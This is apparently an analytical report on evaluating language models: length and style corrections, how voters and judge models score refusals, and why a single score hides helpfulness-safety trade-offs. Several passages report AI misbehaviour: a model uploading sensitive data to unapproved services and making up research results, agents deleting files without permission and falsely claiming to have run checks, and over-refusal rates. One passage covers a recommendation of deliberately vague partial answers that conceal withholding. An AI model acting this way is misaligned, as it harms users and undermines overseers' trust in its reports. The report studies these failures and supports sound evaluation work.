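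The correction makes scores harder to manipulate but does not remove the effect of length. GPT-4 Turbo's corrected win rate ranged from 41.9% for the concise version to 51.6% for the detailed one, a gap of 68 rating points, compared with 313 before the correction. For Claude 2.1, the gap shrank only from 201 points to 116. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar result for a version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow length instructions. Its corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29%, depending on the requested length.

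The correction also gives developers a new way to cheat, by cutting every weak answer to a few characters and leaving the strong ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. They therefore penalize large values of φ, which reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%. As a side effect, a model whose answers were consistently longer than the reference model's by nearly the same amount would avoid most of the correction, because the regression could explain its wins equally well by general strength.

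With the length correction, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Arena did not yet correct its ratings for length, so this suggests that longer answers had a greater advantage with the judge model than with human voters, but not that the voters were indifferent to length.

### Style control on Arena

Arena applies a similar correction to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it by adding four differences between the answers to the Bradley–Terry regression: their length in tokens and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each difference is a proportion:

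(A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value)

Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 520 and 500 (0.02). Arena rescales the four differences to make their effects comparable, then estimates the ratings and the style effects together:

log-odds that A wins = ln 10 × (a − b)/400 + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here a and b are the two models' ratings, each z is the rescaled difference in one style feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature. Arena publishes the ratings without the style terms. Unlike AlpacaEval, it estimates one length effect for all models. The regression can separate this effect from the ratings because the difference in length between the same two models' responses varies from prompt to prompt.

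Style control changed some ranks in August 2024. Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length had by far the largest effect. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when LMSYS corrected for length as well as formatting, so most of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

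Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, estimated the same effects from their own votes. Ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model. People compared these assistants with one another and with NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own assistant built on that model. The agents then received the votes on their assistants and trained them further for a second round.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
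|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

Brackets show 95% intervals. Arena's coefficient of 0.249 means that a length advantage of one standard deviation is worth 43 rating points, enough to win 56% of comparisons between otherwise equal models. The RSI Arena estimates are much less certain because they come from only 795 and 1,096 votes. Even so, both intervals for lists lie above Arena's value, so a correction estimated on one site may not suit another.

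In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, yet the interval for the length coefficient includes zero. In the regression, the models themselves or their formatting must account for most of those wins.

### What a corrected rating predicts

The gap between two corrected ratings predicts how often one model would beat the other if their answers did not differ in length or formatting. With a 100-point gap, the higher-rated model would win 64% of such comparisons. Predicting votes on the models' usual answers requires adding the style terms back. With Arena's 2024 length coefficient, a model that is seven points ahead and usually writes answers one standard deviation longer should win 57% of votes, rather than the 51% predicted by the rating gap alone.

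The second round of RSI Arena shows how far the two predictions can differ. The corrected ratings of NVIDIA Instruct and the assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra were seven points apart, which implies an almost even match. But in 65 direct comparisons, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 and lost 18. Its win rate was 66%, give or take 11 percentage points, with the other eight comparisons counted as half wins. Voters clearly preferred its answers as written, even though the regression showed little difference between the models apart from style.

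Arena's leaderboard has shown style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues. If the November 2026 ratings are style-controlled, the win rates calculated from them earlier in this report also apply only to answers of similar length and formatting.

### Is length part of quality?

A longer answer is sometimes better because of its extra content. For example, an answer about two medicines may be longer because it warns that they interact dangerously. If voters prefer it for the warning, the regression may still attribute some of its wins to length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a worked explanation, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone. The same problem arises there, and LMArena notes that a positive tone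 may go together with better answers.

The main reply is that uncorrected scores reward padding. GPT-4 Turbo gained 14 percentage points on AlpacaEval from a single added instruction, without further training. Style control also removes only the average benefit of extra length, so a model whose extra sentences are more useful than most still gets credit for the difference. But some of that average benefit is real value, and the correction removes it too.

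One of the RSI Arena models shows why length and quality are hard to separate. Between the first and second rounds, the median answer of the assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its length-corrected rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA Instruct to 35 points below. The original answers may have been too short to be useful, in which case the improvement was real, or the correction may have been too weak for such a large change in length.

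An evaluator could find out whether formatting itself wins votes by showing some voters an answer with bold text and headings and others the same words without them. Length is harder to test because adding sentences usually adds content, so it is better to publish ratings both with and without a correction for length than to choose one. Although neither rating measures whether answers are correct, the uncorrected one estimates which answers people will choose, and the corrected one helps to show whether a model is winning by writing more.

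### How voters score refusals

LMSYS suggested that words typical of refusals could be another feature in the regression. The corrected ratings would then compare models as if they had refused equally often. Arena's four style features do not include refusals, so a vote against a refusal lowers the model's rating, except for any effect that the correction attributes to the answer being short or plain.

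*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) measured how voters on Arena react to refusals. It used 49,938 of the 57,477 votes that Xing and others also analyzed, keeping only comparisons in which each model answered a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier, which was about 88% accurate, to label the rest. The labels separate ethical refusals, which cite an objection to the request, from technical refusals, which cite a lack of the necessary information or ability.

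Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals won 16%, and ethical refusals won 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers, and technical refusals won 13%. Voters penalized ethical refusals less when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one about illegal activity, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the specific request.

Ethical refusals may still be common in newer models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified 3,200 answers and found that most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which put the blame on the user.

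### Judge models penalize ethical refusals less

In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same comparisons. The last column of the table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points, relative to an ordinary answer that has the same length and similarity to the prompt and faces the same kind of opposing answer. It combines Pasch's regression estimates for wins and losses, counting a tie as half a win.

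| Kind of refusal | Judge | Wins | Ties | Losses | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Voters | 8% | 41% | 51% | −30 |
| Ethical | GPT-4o | 31% | 19% | 50% | −9 |
| Ethical | Llama 3 70B | 27% | 15% | 58% | −20 |
| Technical | Voters | 16% | 39% | 46% | −18 |
| Technical | GPT-4o | 27% | 14% | 59% | −19 |
| Technical | Llama 3 70B | 24% | 9% | 66% | −27 |

Pasch emphasizes that ethical refusals won nearly four times as often with GPT-4o as the judge as they did with voters. The refusals lost almost as often with GPT-4o as with voters, so much of the difference comes from GPT-4o declaring fewer ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the refusals' win rate was 28.5% with voters and 40.5% with GPT-4o.

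Fewer ties do not explain the whole difference. GPT-4o also declared fewer ties for technical refusals, but its adjusted penalty for them was about the same as the voters'. Llama 3 70B penalised technical refusals more than voters did and ethical refusals less. Both judge models therefore treated ethical refusals more favourably than voters did, relative to technical ones.

Pasch calls this a moderation bias and attributes it to the judge models' safety training. Another possible reason is that Arena's voters wrote the requests and wanted answers, while a judge model reads someone else's request. People reading a stranger's request for help with a crime might also favour the refusal. Pasch's data cannot separate these explanations, but a test with human judges who had not written the prompts could.

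Replacing voters with a judge model changes how much a refusal lowers a model's rating. A benchmark with GPT-4o as the judge may rank a cautious model higher than Arena does, even if the judge and the voters agree on every answer that isn't a refusal.

### Do refusals drive users away?

A vote shows which of two answers a user prefers, but not what the user does when the only answer is a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, checked logs from two large conversation datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, to see whether users sent another message after the assistant's first reply.

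People who send risky prompts tend to have shorter conversations whether or not the assistant helps them, so simply comparing refused users with others would be misleading. Kireyev's method relies on the partly random way a model picks its words, which means it sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. In one pair, two users sent Vicuna 13B exactly the same request for a violent gangster speech. The model refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who continued.

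Few pairs match this closely, so the main estimate uses all conversations whose prompts had at least a small risk score from OpenAI's moderation system:

1. A judge model labels each first reply as a refusal or not, with a second model as a backup.
2. Kireyev represents each prompt by its risk score and an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings.
3. Statistical models predict from these numbers how likely a refusal is, and how likely the user is to continue with and without one.
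4. The method averages the predicted effects and uses the observed outcomes to correct errors in the predictions.

The result is an estimate of how much refusals reduced the share of users who continued, among those the model refused. The analysis covers 15 models in 19 combinations of model and dataset. Thirteen of these combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, refusals reduced the share by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. In the other six, Kireyev found no clear effect.

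The effect was largest for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and smaller for the versions of November 2023 (13.4 points) and January 2024 (9.8 points). For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points among WildChat users in general but 2.9 in a sample with more risky prompts, so the effect of a refusal depends on the users as well as the model. Adjusting for the prompts sometimes made a large difference. For Koala 13B, it reduced an apparent loss of 21 points to 3, which was no longer statistically significant.

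These estimates assume that the embedding and risk score capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's next step. Both could miss, for example, the wording of an attempt to get around a model's safeguards. In six of the 13 cases, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result. A weaker factor could overturn the other seven.

Continuing a conversation is also an ambiguous sign. A user may leave because the first answer was all they needed, or stay to argue with a refusal. In a risky sample for GPT-3.5, refusals seemed to raise continuation by 8.2 points, though the interval ran from −5.9 to 22.2. After a refusal, 78% of the user messages that contained any text repeated or escalated the refused request. The finding that voters rarely choose a refusal over an ordinary answer is therefore compatible with logs in which many users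 keep talking to an assistant that has refused them.

### Explained and partial refusals

Two controlled studies tested whether assistants can refuse in ways that users mind less. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate eight answers each. The researchers chose 20 requests that could be innocent or malicious and gave participants a motive for each. For example, a participant requesting classic jokes was either compiling a humorous book or looking for material to offend people. Each answer was a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of related help, a vague partial answer, or a full answer.

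Participants preferred full answers even when their assigned motive was malicious. The ratings depended most on how well the answer matched participants' expectations, and motive had almost no effect. Partial answers did best among the alternatives to full help, drawing less than half as many negative reactions as flat refusals. Zheng and colleagues also tested six reward models, which score answers during training, and found that these models undervalued partial answers.

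Zheng and colleagues recommend partial answers, in which the assistant appears cooperative but is deliberately vague and never says that it is withholding anything. The recommendation calls for caution, since users may rate these answers highly because they do not notice the refusal. The study also left out requests that are harmful whatever the motive, so the preference for full answers may not extend to those.

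The other experiment was about refusals for lack of knowledge. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed each of 599 people in the United States 18 questions with prepared answers. For one group, half the answers were correct and half were false. For the other four groups, two or four of the answers were refusals, given with or without a short reason, such as the assistant having found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

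| Refusals among 18 answers | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare, but the smaller increase with four refusals was not statistically significant. Even with reasons, two refusals lowered average satisfaction over all 18 answers from 3.38 to 3.21. The low ratings of the two refusals account for essentially all of that drop, which fits the finding that participants rated the other answers about the same in every group.

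Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. A vote based on satisfaction can therefore favour a model that guesses over one that admits it does not know. However, the participants had not asked the questions themselves and did not have to act on the answers. They might have judged false answers more harshly if the mistakes had affected them.

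### What a low vote for a refusal means

Pasch categorizes refusals as ethical based on the reason the model gives, not on whether the request was harmful. The category includes refusing to help someone stalk a former partner, and also refusing to explain how to kill a frozen computer process because the model misreads the word "kill". The rating counts a vote against either refusal as the same loss, although only a vote against the second is evidence that the model should have helped.

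A vote against a refusal shows only that the person who asked preferred the other answer, not whether the request was harmless, the other answer was true, or helping would have hurt someone else. The penalty for refusing is smaller on sensitive prompts, which suggests that some voters take harm into account, but a person making a harmful request is poorly placed to judge whether an assistant should grant it. Judge models tolerate refusals more than voters do, but this doesn't show that the refusals were right, since the models may also favor refusals of harmless requests.

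To test whether a model refuses the right requests, an evaluator needs people other than the requester to label each request as harmful or harmless. The evaluator can then report how often the model refuses in each group. Votes can still help choose between two ways of refusing the same harmful request, as long as both make clear that the assistant is declining. Combining votes on refusals with votes on ordinary answers mixes safety with helpfulness, which matters most when an evaluator uses a single number to rank a cautious model against a compliant one.

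## Why one number cannot represent a trade-off between helpfulness and safety

Suppose assistant U helps with almost any request, while assistant S refuses requests that look harmful. U is slightly better on harmless prompts, where it beats S 52% of the time. On harmful prompts, judges prefer S 90% of the time, so U wins only 10%. If a share h of the prompts is harmful, U's overall win rate is

0.52(1 − h) + 0.10h = 0.52 − 0.42h

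This is above 50% only when fewer than about 4.8% of the prompts are harmful. It also depends on who judges, because people who made the harmful requests themselves may prefer U's compliance, much as Arena's voters mostly rejected ethical refusals.

| Share of harmful prompts | How often judges prefer U on them | U's win rate | U's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 49.9% | −1 |
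| 1% | 10% | 51.6% | 11 |
| 5% | 80% | 53.4% | 24 |

U and S behave the same way in every row. Formally, this is the same problem as weighing coding prompts against writing prompts, except in who bears the loss. A user who gets a slightly worse poem may get better code from the same assistant the next day, but someone whose former partner uses the assistant to track them down gains nothing from the better letters it writes for other people.

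An average lets gains on harmless prompts offset losses on harmful ones. If 5% of the prompts are harmful, one extra percentage point on the harmless prompts makes up for 19 lost points on the harmful ones. If 1% are harmful, it makes up for 99. The evaluator may never have chosen this ratio, because it depends on what share of the test prompts happened to be harmful.

### Different assistants with the same score

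Two other assistants, V and W, could have the same overall win rate against S as U does. Suppose again that 5% of the prompts are harmful.

| Assistant | Win rate against S, harmless prompts | Win rate against S, harmful prompts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 52.0% | 10% | 49.9% |
| V | 50.0% | 48% | 49.9% |
| W | 47.9% | 88% | 49.9% |

V is about as good as S on both kinds of prompt. W is a little less useful than S for ordinary work but handles harmful requests better, perhaps because it explains its refusals or catches requests that S misses. A school choosing an assistant for its pupils would probably want W and certainly not U. But it could not tell U, V and W apart by their overall win rates, which are all 49.9%, or by the corresponding ratings, which are all just under one point below S's.

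Averaging scores instead of votes causes the same problem. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes an index of AI models in which each total is the unweighted average of three part-scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash has part-scores of 55, 95 and 68, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 51, 96 and 71, but both have a total of 73 and a grade of B, "Good". EuroSafeAI publishes the part-scores beside the total, so readers can see the difference. But all three part-scores concern alignment, so the table does not show how useful either model is.

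### How severity disappears

A lost comparison counts the same whether the losing answer contained a clumsy sentence or instructions that could kill someone. Suppose two assistants are evenly matched, and one starts giving a disastrous answer to one prompt in 1,000. Even if every one of those answers replaces one that would have won, the assistant's win rate falls only from 50% to 49.9%, which lowers its Elo rating by about 0.7 points. If half of those comparisons would have been losses anyway, the drop is half as large.

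A change this small is almost impossible to detect in a win rate. Measuring a win rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 960,000 comparisons. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the disastrous answer has a 45% chance of never appearing. Even a perfectly measured fall of 0.1 points would not show whether the assistant had given disastrous answers or had become slightly worse at greetings.

Real failure rates can be in this range. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes a figure from OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees, the model did something that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". OpenAI's examples include uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. If every such act turned a win into a loss, a 50% win rate would fall by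 0.25 percentage points, or 1.7 rating points. That is less than the margin of error for any model near the top of Arena's text leaderboard.

Some evaluations of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, record severity directly. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a judge model reads each session and marks whether a particular kind of misbehaviour occurred and, if so, whether it was severe. A case is severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse. The judge model separately marks cases that were hard to decide.

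*ODCV-Bench* tests agents in 40 scenarios where they can meet a performance target by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. It grades severity from 0 to 5 and reports the average grade and the share of scenarios graded 3 or higher. Together, these two figures give more information than either alone, but they still don't show the full distribution of grades.

| Grades above zero in 40 scenarios | Share graded 3 or higher | Average severity |
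|---|---|---|
| Five scenarios graded 1 | 0% | 0.125 |
| One graded 3 and two graded 1 | 2.5% | 0.125 |
| One graded 5 | 2.5% | 0.125 |

All of these agents have the same average, and the agent with one moderate violation has the same share of serious cases as the agent with one violation of the worst kind. An evaluator who cares most about the worst outcomes should therefore publish the number of cases at each grade and describe the worst ones.

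### Separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness

In 2022, Bai and colleagues gave their models separate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also measured how far the two aims conflict. They used preference models, which learn from people's choices to predict which of two answers people will prefer. A preference model trained mainly on choices about one quality did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other, so it must have picked the wrong answer systematically. This makes sense for a request such as help with planning a bank robbery, where the more helpful answer is usually the more harmful one.

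Separate scores for helpfulness and safety showed a difference that a helpfulness score alone would not have shown. Crowdworkers found it far easier to provoke harmful answers from assistants trained only to be helpful than from those trained to be both helpful and safe. The assistants trained for both were still very helpful.

Bai and colleagues also found that the conflict is only partial. A preference model trained on both sets of choices learned to reward help with ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger preference models did better on both sets, and their results depended less on the ratio of one set to the other. A single score can therefore reward the right behaviour on each prompt, but information is lost when an evaluator averages over prompts and has to decide how much weight to give a good refusal relative to a good letter.

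Their two scores came from different conversations, so the researchers did not have judgements of the same pair of answers on both qualities.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected such judgements. For each pair of answers to a prompt, crowdworkers went through the following steps:

1. Label each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
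2. Say which of the two answers is more helpful, ignoring harm.
3. Say which of the two is less harmful, ignoring helpfulness.

One of their examples is a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is a refusal that mentions the legal risks, and the other is complete and well organized. The complete answer wins on helpfulness and the refusal wins on harmlessness. A judge who could give only one verdict would have to decide which matters more, and the recorded verdict would not show how the judge made that decision.

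Crowdworkers also agreed more often when the questions were separate. They agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of harmlessness judgements, but on only 61.65% when a single question covered both. This fits the idea that people weigh the two qualities differently. But the difference is fairly small, and people still disagreed on about a third of the separate judgements, so much of the disagreement has other causes.

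Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. They published separate Elo scores for helpfulness and safety, along with win rates against the original model, and reported that human evaluators found clear improvements in both qualities.

#### A harmfulness score with a meaningful zero

Bradley–Terry ratings have no natural zero, so the safest model in a pool may still be dangerous. Dai and colleagues solved this for individual answers by combining the comparisons with the safe and unsafe labels. They trained a model to give each answer a harmfulness score C, such that

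chance that the answer is unsafe = 1 / (1 + e^(−C))

An answer with a score of 0 has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and one with a score of 2 has an 88% chance. The researchers describe 0 as the score of an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe. These probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry formula for comparing an answer with that imaginary one.

This fixed point let them treat safety as a limit. They wanted the assistant to be as helpful as possible while every answer had a score of zero or less. Since they could not guarantee this for every answer, they limited the average instead:

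average of C + d ≤ 0

The researchers choose the constant d, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. During training, a penalty for harmfulness grows when average harmfulness is over the limit and shrinks when it is under. The weight on safety therefore changes to meet the limit, whereas a conventional combined score fixes it in advance.

Limiting the average score brings back the problem of severity. If nine answers score −1 and one scores 8, the average is −0.1. This meets the limit when d is zero, although the answer that scores 8 is almost certainly unsafe. Setting d to 0.5 would rule out this set of answers, but a model could still pass with the same dangerous answer if its other answers were safer.

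### What two ratings still leave out

Rating helpfulness and safety separately removes the hidden decision about how to weigh one against the other, but each rating still depends on the opponents, the treatment of ties, the judge and the mix of prompts.

The safety rating also depends on which harmful prompts the evaluator uses. If most are crude requests for insults or bomb-making instructions, nearly every modern assistant will refuse, and the rating will mostly reflect how politely it refuses. If most come from skilled attackers, the rating will measure resistance to manipulation. An assistant can rank high on one set of prompts and low on the other.

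Points on the two scales are not equivalent either. A 100-point lead in politeness of refusals matters much less than a 100-point lead in not giving out working instructions for a weapon. Adding or averaging the two ratings produces a single number again, with arbitrary weights on each rating.

An assistant that refuses everything may get an excellent safety rating. A helpfulness rating will reflect unnecessary refusals if the prompts include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about killing a frozen computer process. If the prompts include only requests for recipes and essays, an assistant could refuse many innocent questions about medicine or computer security without lowering either rating.

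### Reporting both qualities in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI reported helpfulness and safety separately in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes a training method introduced with GPT-5. The method rewards an assistant for being as helpful as safety rules allow, instead of training it to either comply fully or refuse. OpenAI also measured the severity of unsafe answers, so readers can distinguish an assistant whose failures are mild from one that fails equally often but more dangerously.

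Arena's text leaderboard still gives one rating for overall preference, but Arena now also publishes measures of other qualities. In July 2026, it launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference. The Alignment Index followed on 8 October, comparing 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which they worked as agents for real users.

The index covers failures such as deleting files without permission and falsely claiming to have run checks. Arena's changelog also lists false attribution. These failures mainly harm the user who assigned the task. The index does not measure how often a model helps with requests that would harm someone else, so it cannot serve as a safety score for comparing U and S. It also combines failures of very different severity, such as a deleted database and an invented check, which may call for different precautions.

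Readers can still compare the index with Arena's measures of agents' performance. Arena listed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models on alignment. Arena's weekly tables show that Opus 5.5, at its maximum setting, entered the agent performance ranking in first place that same week. A chart from later that autumn, Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, gives performance scores of +20.35% for Opus 5.5, +15.15% for GPT-6 Astra and +13.72% for GPT-6.1 Sol, all at their maximum settings.

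Arena (2026) changed the method behind its agent rankings on 18 November, so later scores are on a different scale. On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked Opus 5.5 second among 69 entries and GPT-6.1 Sol thirteenth, again at their maximum settings. Grok 4.7 was not in the top fifteen.

Some models therefore do well on both measures, but a high rank for alignment does not guarantee one for performance. This comparison is rough because the two lists are six weeks apart and cover different models. Several models ranked above GPT-6.1 Sol in November had not been released when Arena announced the Alignment Index. Arena ranks alignment and overall agent performance separately, so a company can see when the best performer is not the most reliable model.

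Performance rankings also contain trade-offs. On the Coding Index, Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points, but it was second in task completion, eight points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its overall lead must come from the other parts of the index, which are users' praise and complaints, response to corrections, and reliability with command-line tools. A company that cares only about finished tasks might choose a different model from one that wants an agent its programmers can easily correct.

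The definition of each part also matters. Until 30 September, Arena's score for response to corrections measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. As Arena acknowledged, a model that made no mistakes earned no credit, while one that made many had more chances to pass. Arena now scores every turn it can judge. A safety score could have the same flaw if it rewarded a model for recovering from harmful behaviour but not for avoiding it.

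### A plot, a threshold or stated weights

Suppose an evaluator compares each of four assistants with the same reference model on harmless prompts, and separately measures how often each assistant helps with harmful requests.

| Assistant | Win rate on harmless prompts | Harmful requests it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| F | 60% | 12% |
| G | 58% | 3% |
| H | 55% | 1% |
| J | 54% | 4% |

The simplest remedy is to publish this table and let readers apply their own priorities to it. If the table had 40 assistants instead of four, most readers would need help doing this.

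#### Plotting the frontier

The evaluator can plot each assistant as a point, with helpfulness on one axis and safety on the other. J is worse than both G and H on both measures, so nobody who cares about only these two qualities has a reason to choose it. The remaining three assistants form the Pareto frontier, where moving from one assistant to another improves one quality and worsens the other.

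Arena already uses this kind of plot for performance and cost. On 22 November 2026, 15 of the 59 models with enough cost data were on the frontier of its coding plot. GPT-6 Astra was not, because Gemini 4 Carbon scored 12 points higher and cost $2.17 per task, compared with $13.43 for Astra. Arena could rule Astra out by these measures without deciding how many dollars a rating point is worth. If the plot used a safety measure in place of cost, Arena could rule out assistants like J without deciding how many harmful answers a better essay is worth.

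Measurement error can change which models are on a frontier, just as it can change any ranking. If J's true rate of helping with harmful requests were 0.5% instead of 4%, J would belong on the frontier. The method also rules out fewer models as more qualities are compared, since a model needs to be unusually good in only one respect to stay on the frontier.

#### Setting a threshold first

A second approach is to reject every assistant that fails a safety test and rank the rest by helpfulness. If an assistant may fail on at most 5% of harmful requests, F is rejected and G ranks first. If the limit is 2%, only H remains. Extra helpfulness cannot compensate for failing the test, so this approach suits harms that no number of better letters could justify.

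The choice of limit is a value judgement, and a small measurement error near the limit can change whether an assistant appears to meet it. If G's 3% comes from six failures on 200 harmful prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 6%, so the evaluator cannot be confident that G meets the 5% limit. Strict limits need large tests; for example, to show with 95% confidence that an assistant gives a disastrous answer to fewer than one prompt in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 prompts from the relevant mix with no disastrous answers.

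Separate limits can account for severity. An evaluator might allow a 3% rate of rude or mildly unsuitable answers but reject any assistant that gives usable instructions for a biological weapon even once in the test. Developers get no credit for doing better than a limit requires, so evaluators should publish the safety results even for assistants that pass.

#### Stating the weights

An evaluator who wants a single score can choose the exchange rate openly. For example, the score could be

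win rate on harmless prompts − w × rate of helping with harmful requests

with both rates in percentage points. If w is 1, F scores 48, G 55, H 54 and J 50. F comes first when w is below 0.22, G when it is between 0.22 and 1.5, and H when it is above 1.5. Publishing these ranges shows readers how much they would have to care about harmful help before their choice changed. J never comes first at any weight that penalizes harmful help.

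*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes AA-Omniscience, a test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis that gives explicit weights to a related trade-off, between answering a question and admitting ignorance. It adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for false ones and gives none for refusals, on a scale from −100 to 100. If the reward and penalty are equal, answering raises an assistant's expected score when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty were three times the reward, it would have to be more than 75% likely to be right. Users can compare these numbers with the harm a mistake would do in their own work.

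Even when a score's weights are stated, assistants that behave differently can get the same score. Suppose a score adds one point for each percent of questions answered correctly, subtracts one for each percent answered falsely, and ignores refusals. An assistant that answers 40% correctly and 30% falsely scores 10, as does one that answers 15% correctly and 5% falsely and refuses the rest. Readers need the separate rates to tell which assistant is more cautious.

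Weights can also account for some of the severity that a win rate leaves out, but the result then depends almost entirely on the weights. The assistant discussed earlier is even with its opponent except for one disastrous answer in 1,000. If the disaster counts as ten ordinary losses, the assistant's win rate is 49.5%. If it counts as 1,000, the win rate is 25%, which puts the assistant 191 points behind. The two figures differ only because the evaluator ranks the same disaster as more or less severe.

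*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes a way to adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness after training, and compares it with other methods on both qualities. Some methods rank differently on helpfulness than on harmlessness, so a method's rank on one cannot be used as its rank on the other.

### The case for a single number

A buyer who compares F, G and H on two scales usually still has to choose one. Choosing G over H means accepting two more harmful answers per hundred harmful requests in return for three more wins per hundred harmless ones. Defenders of a single number can fairly argue that someone has to make this trade-off, and that an expert evaluator may make it better than a busy buyer.

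But buyers face different risks. A company that offers an assistant to anonymous members of the public may receive many harmful requests, while one that uses it only to summarize its own contracts may receive almost none. The first might choose H and the second F, and both could be right. A published total ranks the assistants the same way for both companies, and neither can recover the separate rates it needs from that total. If the separate rates are published instead, any buyer who wants a total can calculate one.

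Another defence is that a voter can consider everything in both answers at once, and can decide that a dangerous one should lose however well written it is. No list of separate criteria covers every quality that matters, so an overall judgement might include considerations that the evaluator forgot to list.

As the votes on refusals showed, however, the person who made a request is often a poor judge of its harm. Even perfect voters, who always preferred S on harmful prompts, would not solve the problem. U's win rate would be 49.4% if 5% of the prompts were harmful, but 51.5% if 1% were. They would rank U first in the second case because each vote records which answer is better on one prompt, not whether a small improvement on 99 ordinary requests justifies helping with one crime.

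An empirical defence of using one number is that good qualities tend to go together, so the number might lose little information. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. It found a general alignment factor, similar to the general factor in human intelligence tests, that explains a substantial part of the differences between models. A model that did well on some behaviours therefore tended to do well on others.

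This supports combining related safety measures into one score for rough comparisons of many models. It is little evidence about trading safety for helpfulness, because the 37 behaviours fall under honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human correction) and scheming, none of which is ordinary usefulness. A general factor also describes a tendency across models, and the two models a buyer is choosing between may be an exception.

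One number is enough to choose between two assistants when one is both more helpful and safer, because that assistant will score higher on any mix of prompts. Better training may make such cases more common, as Bai and colleagues' results for assistants trained for both qualities suggest. But readers need separate scores for helpfulness and safety to recognize such a case.
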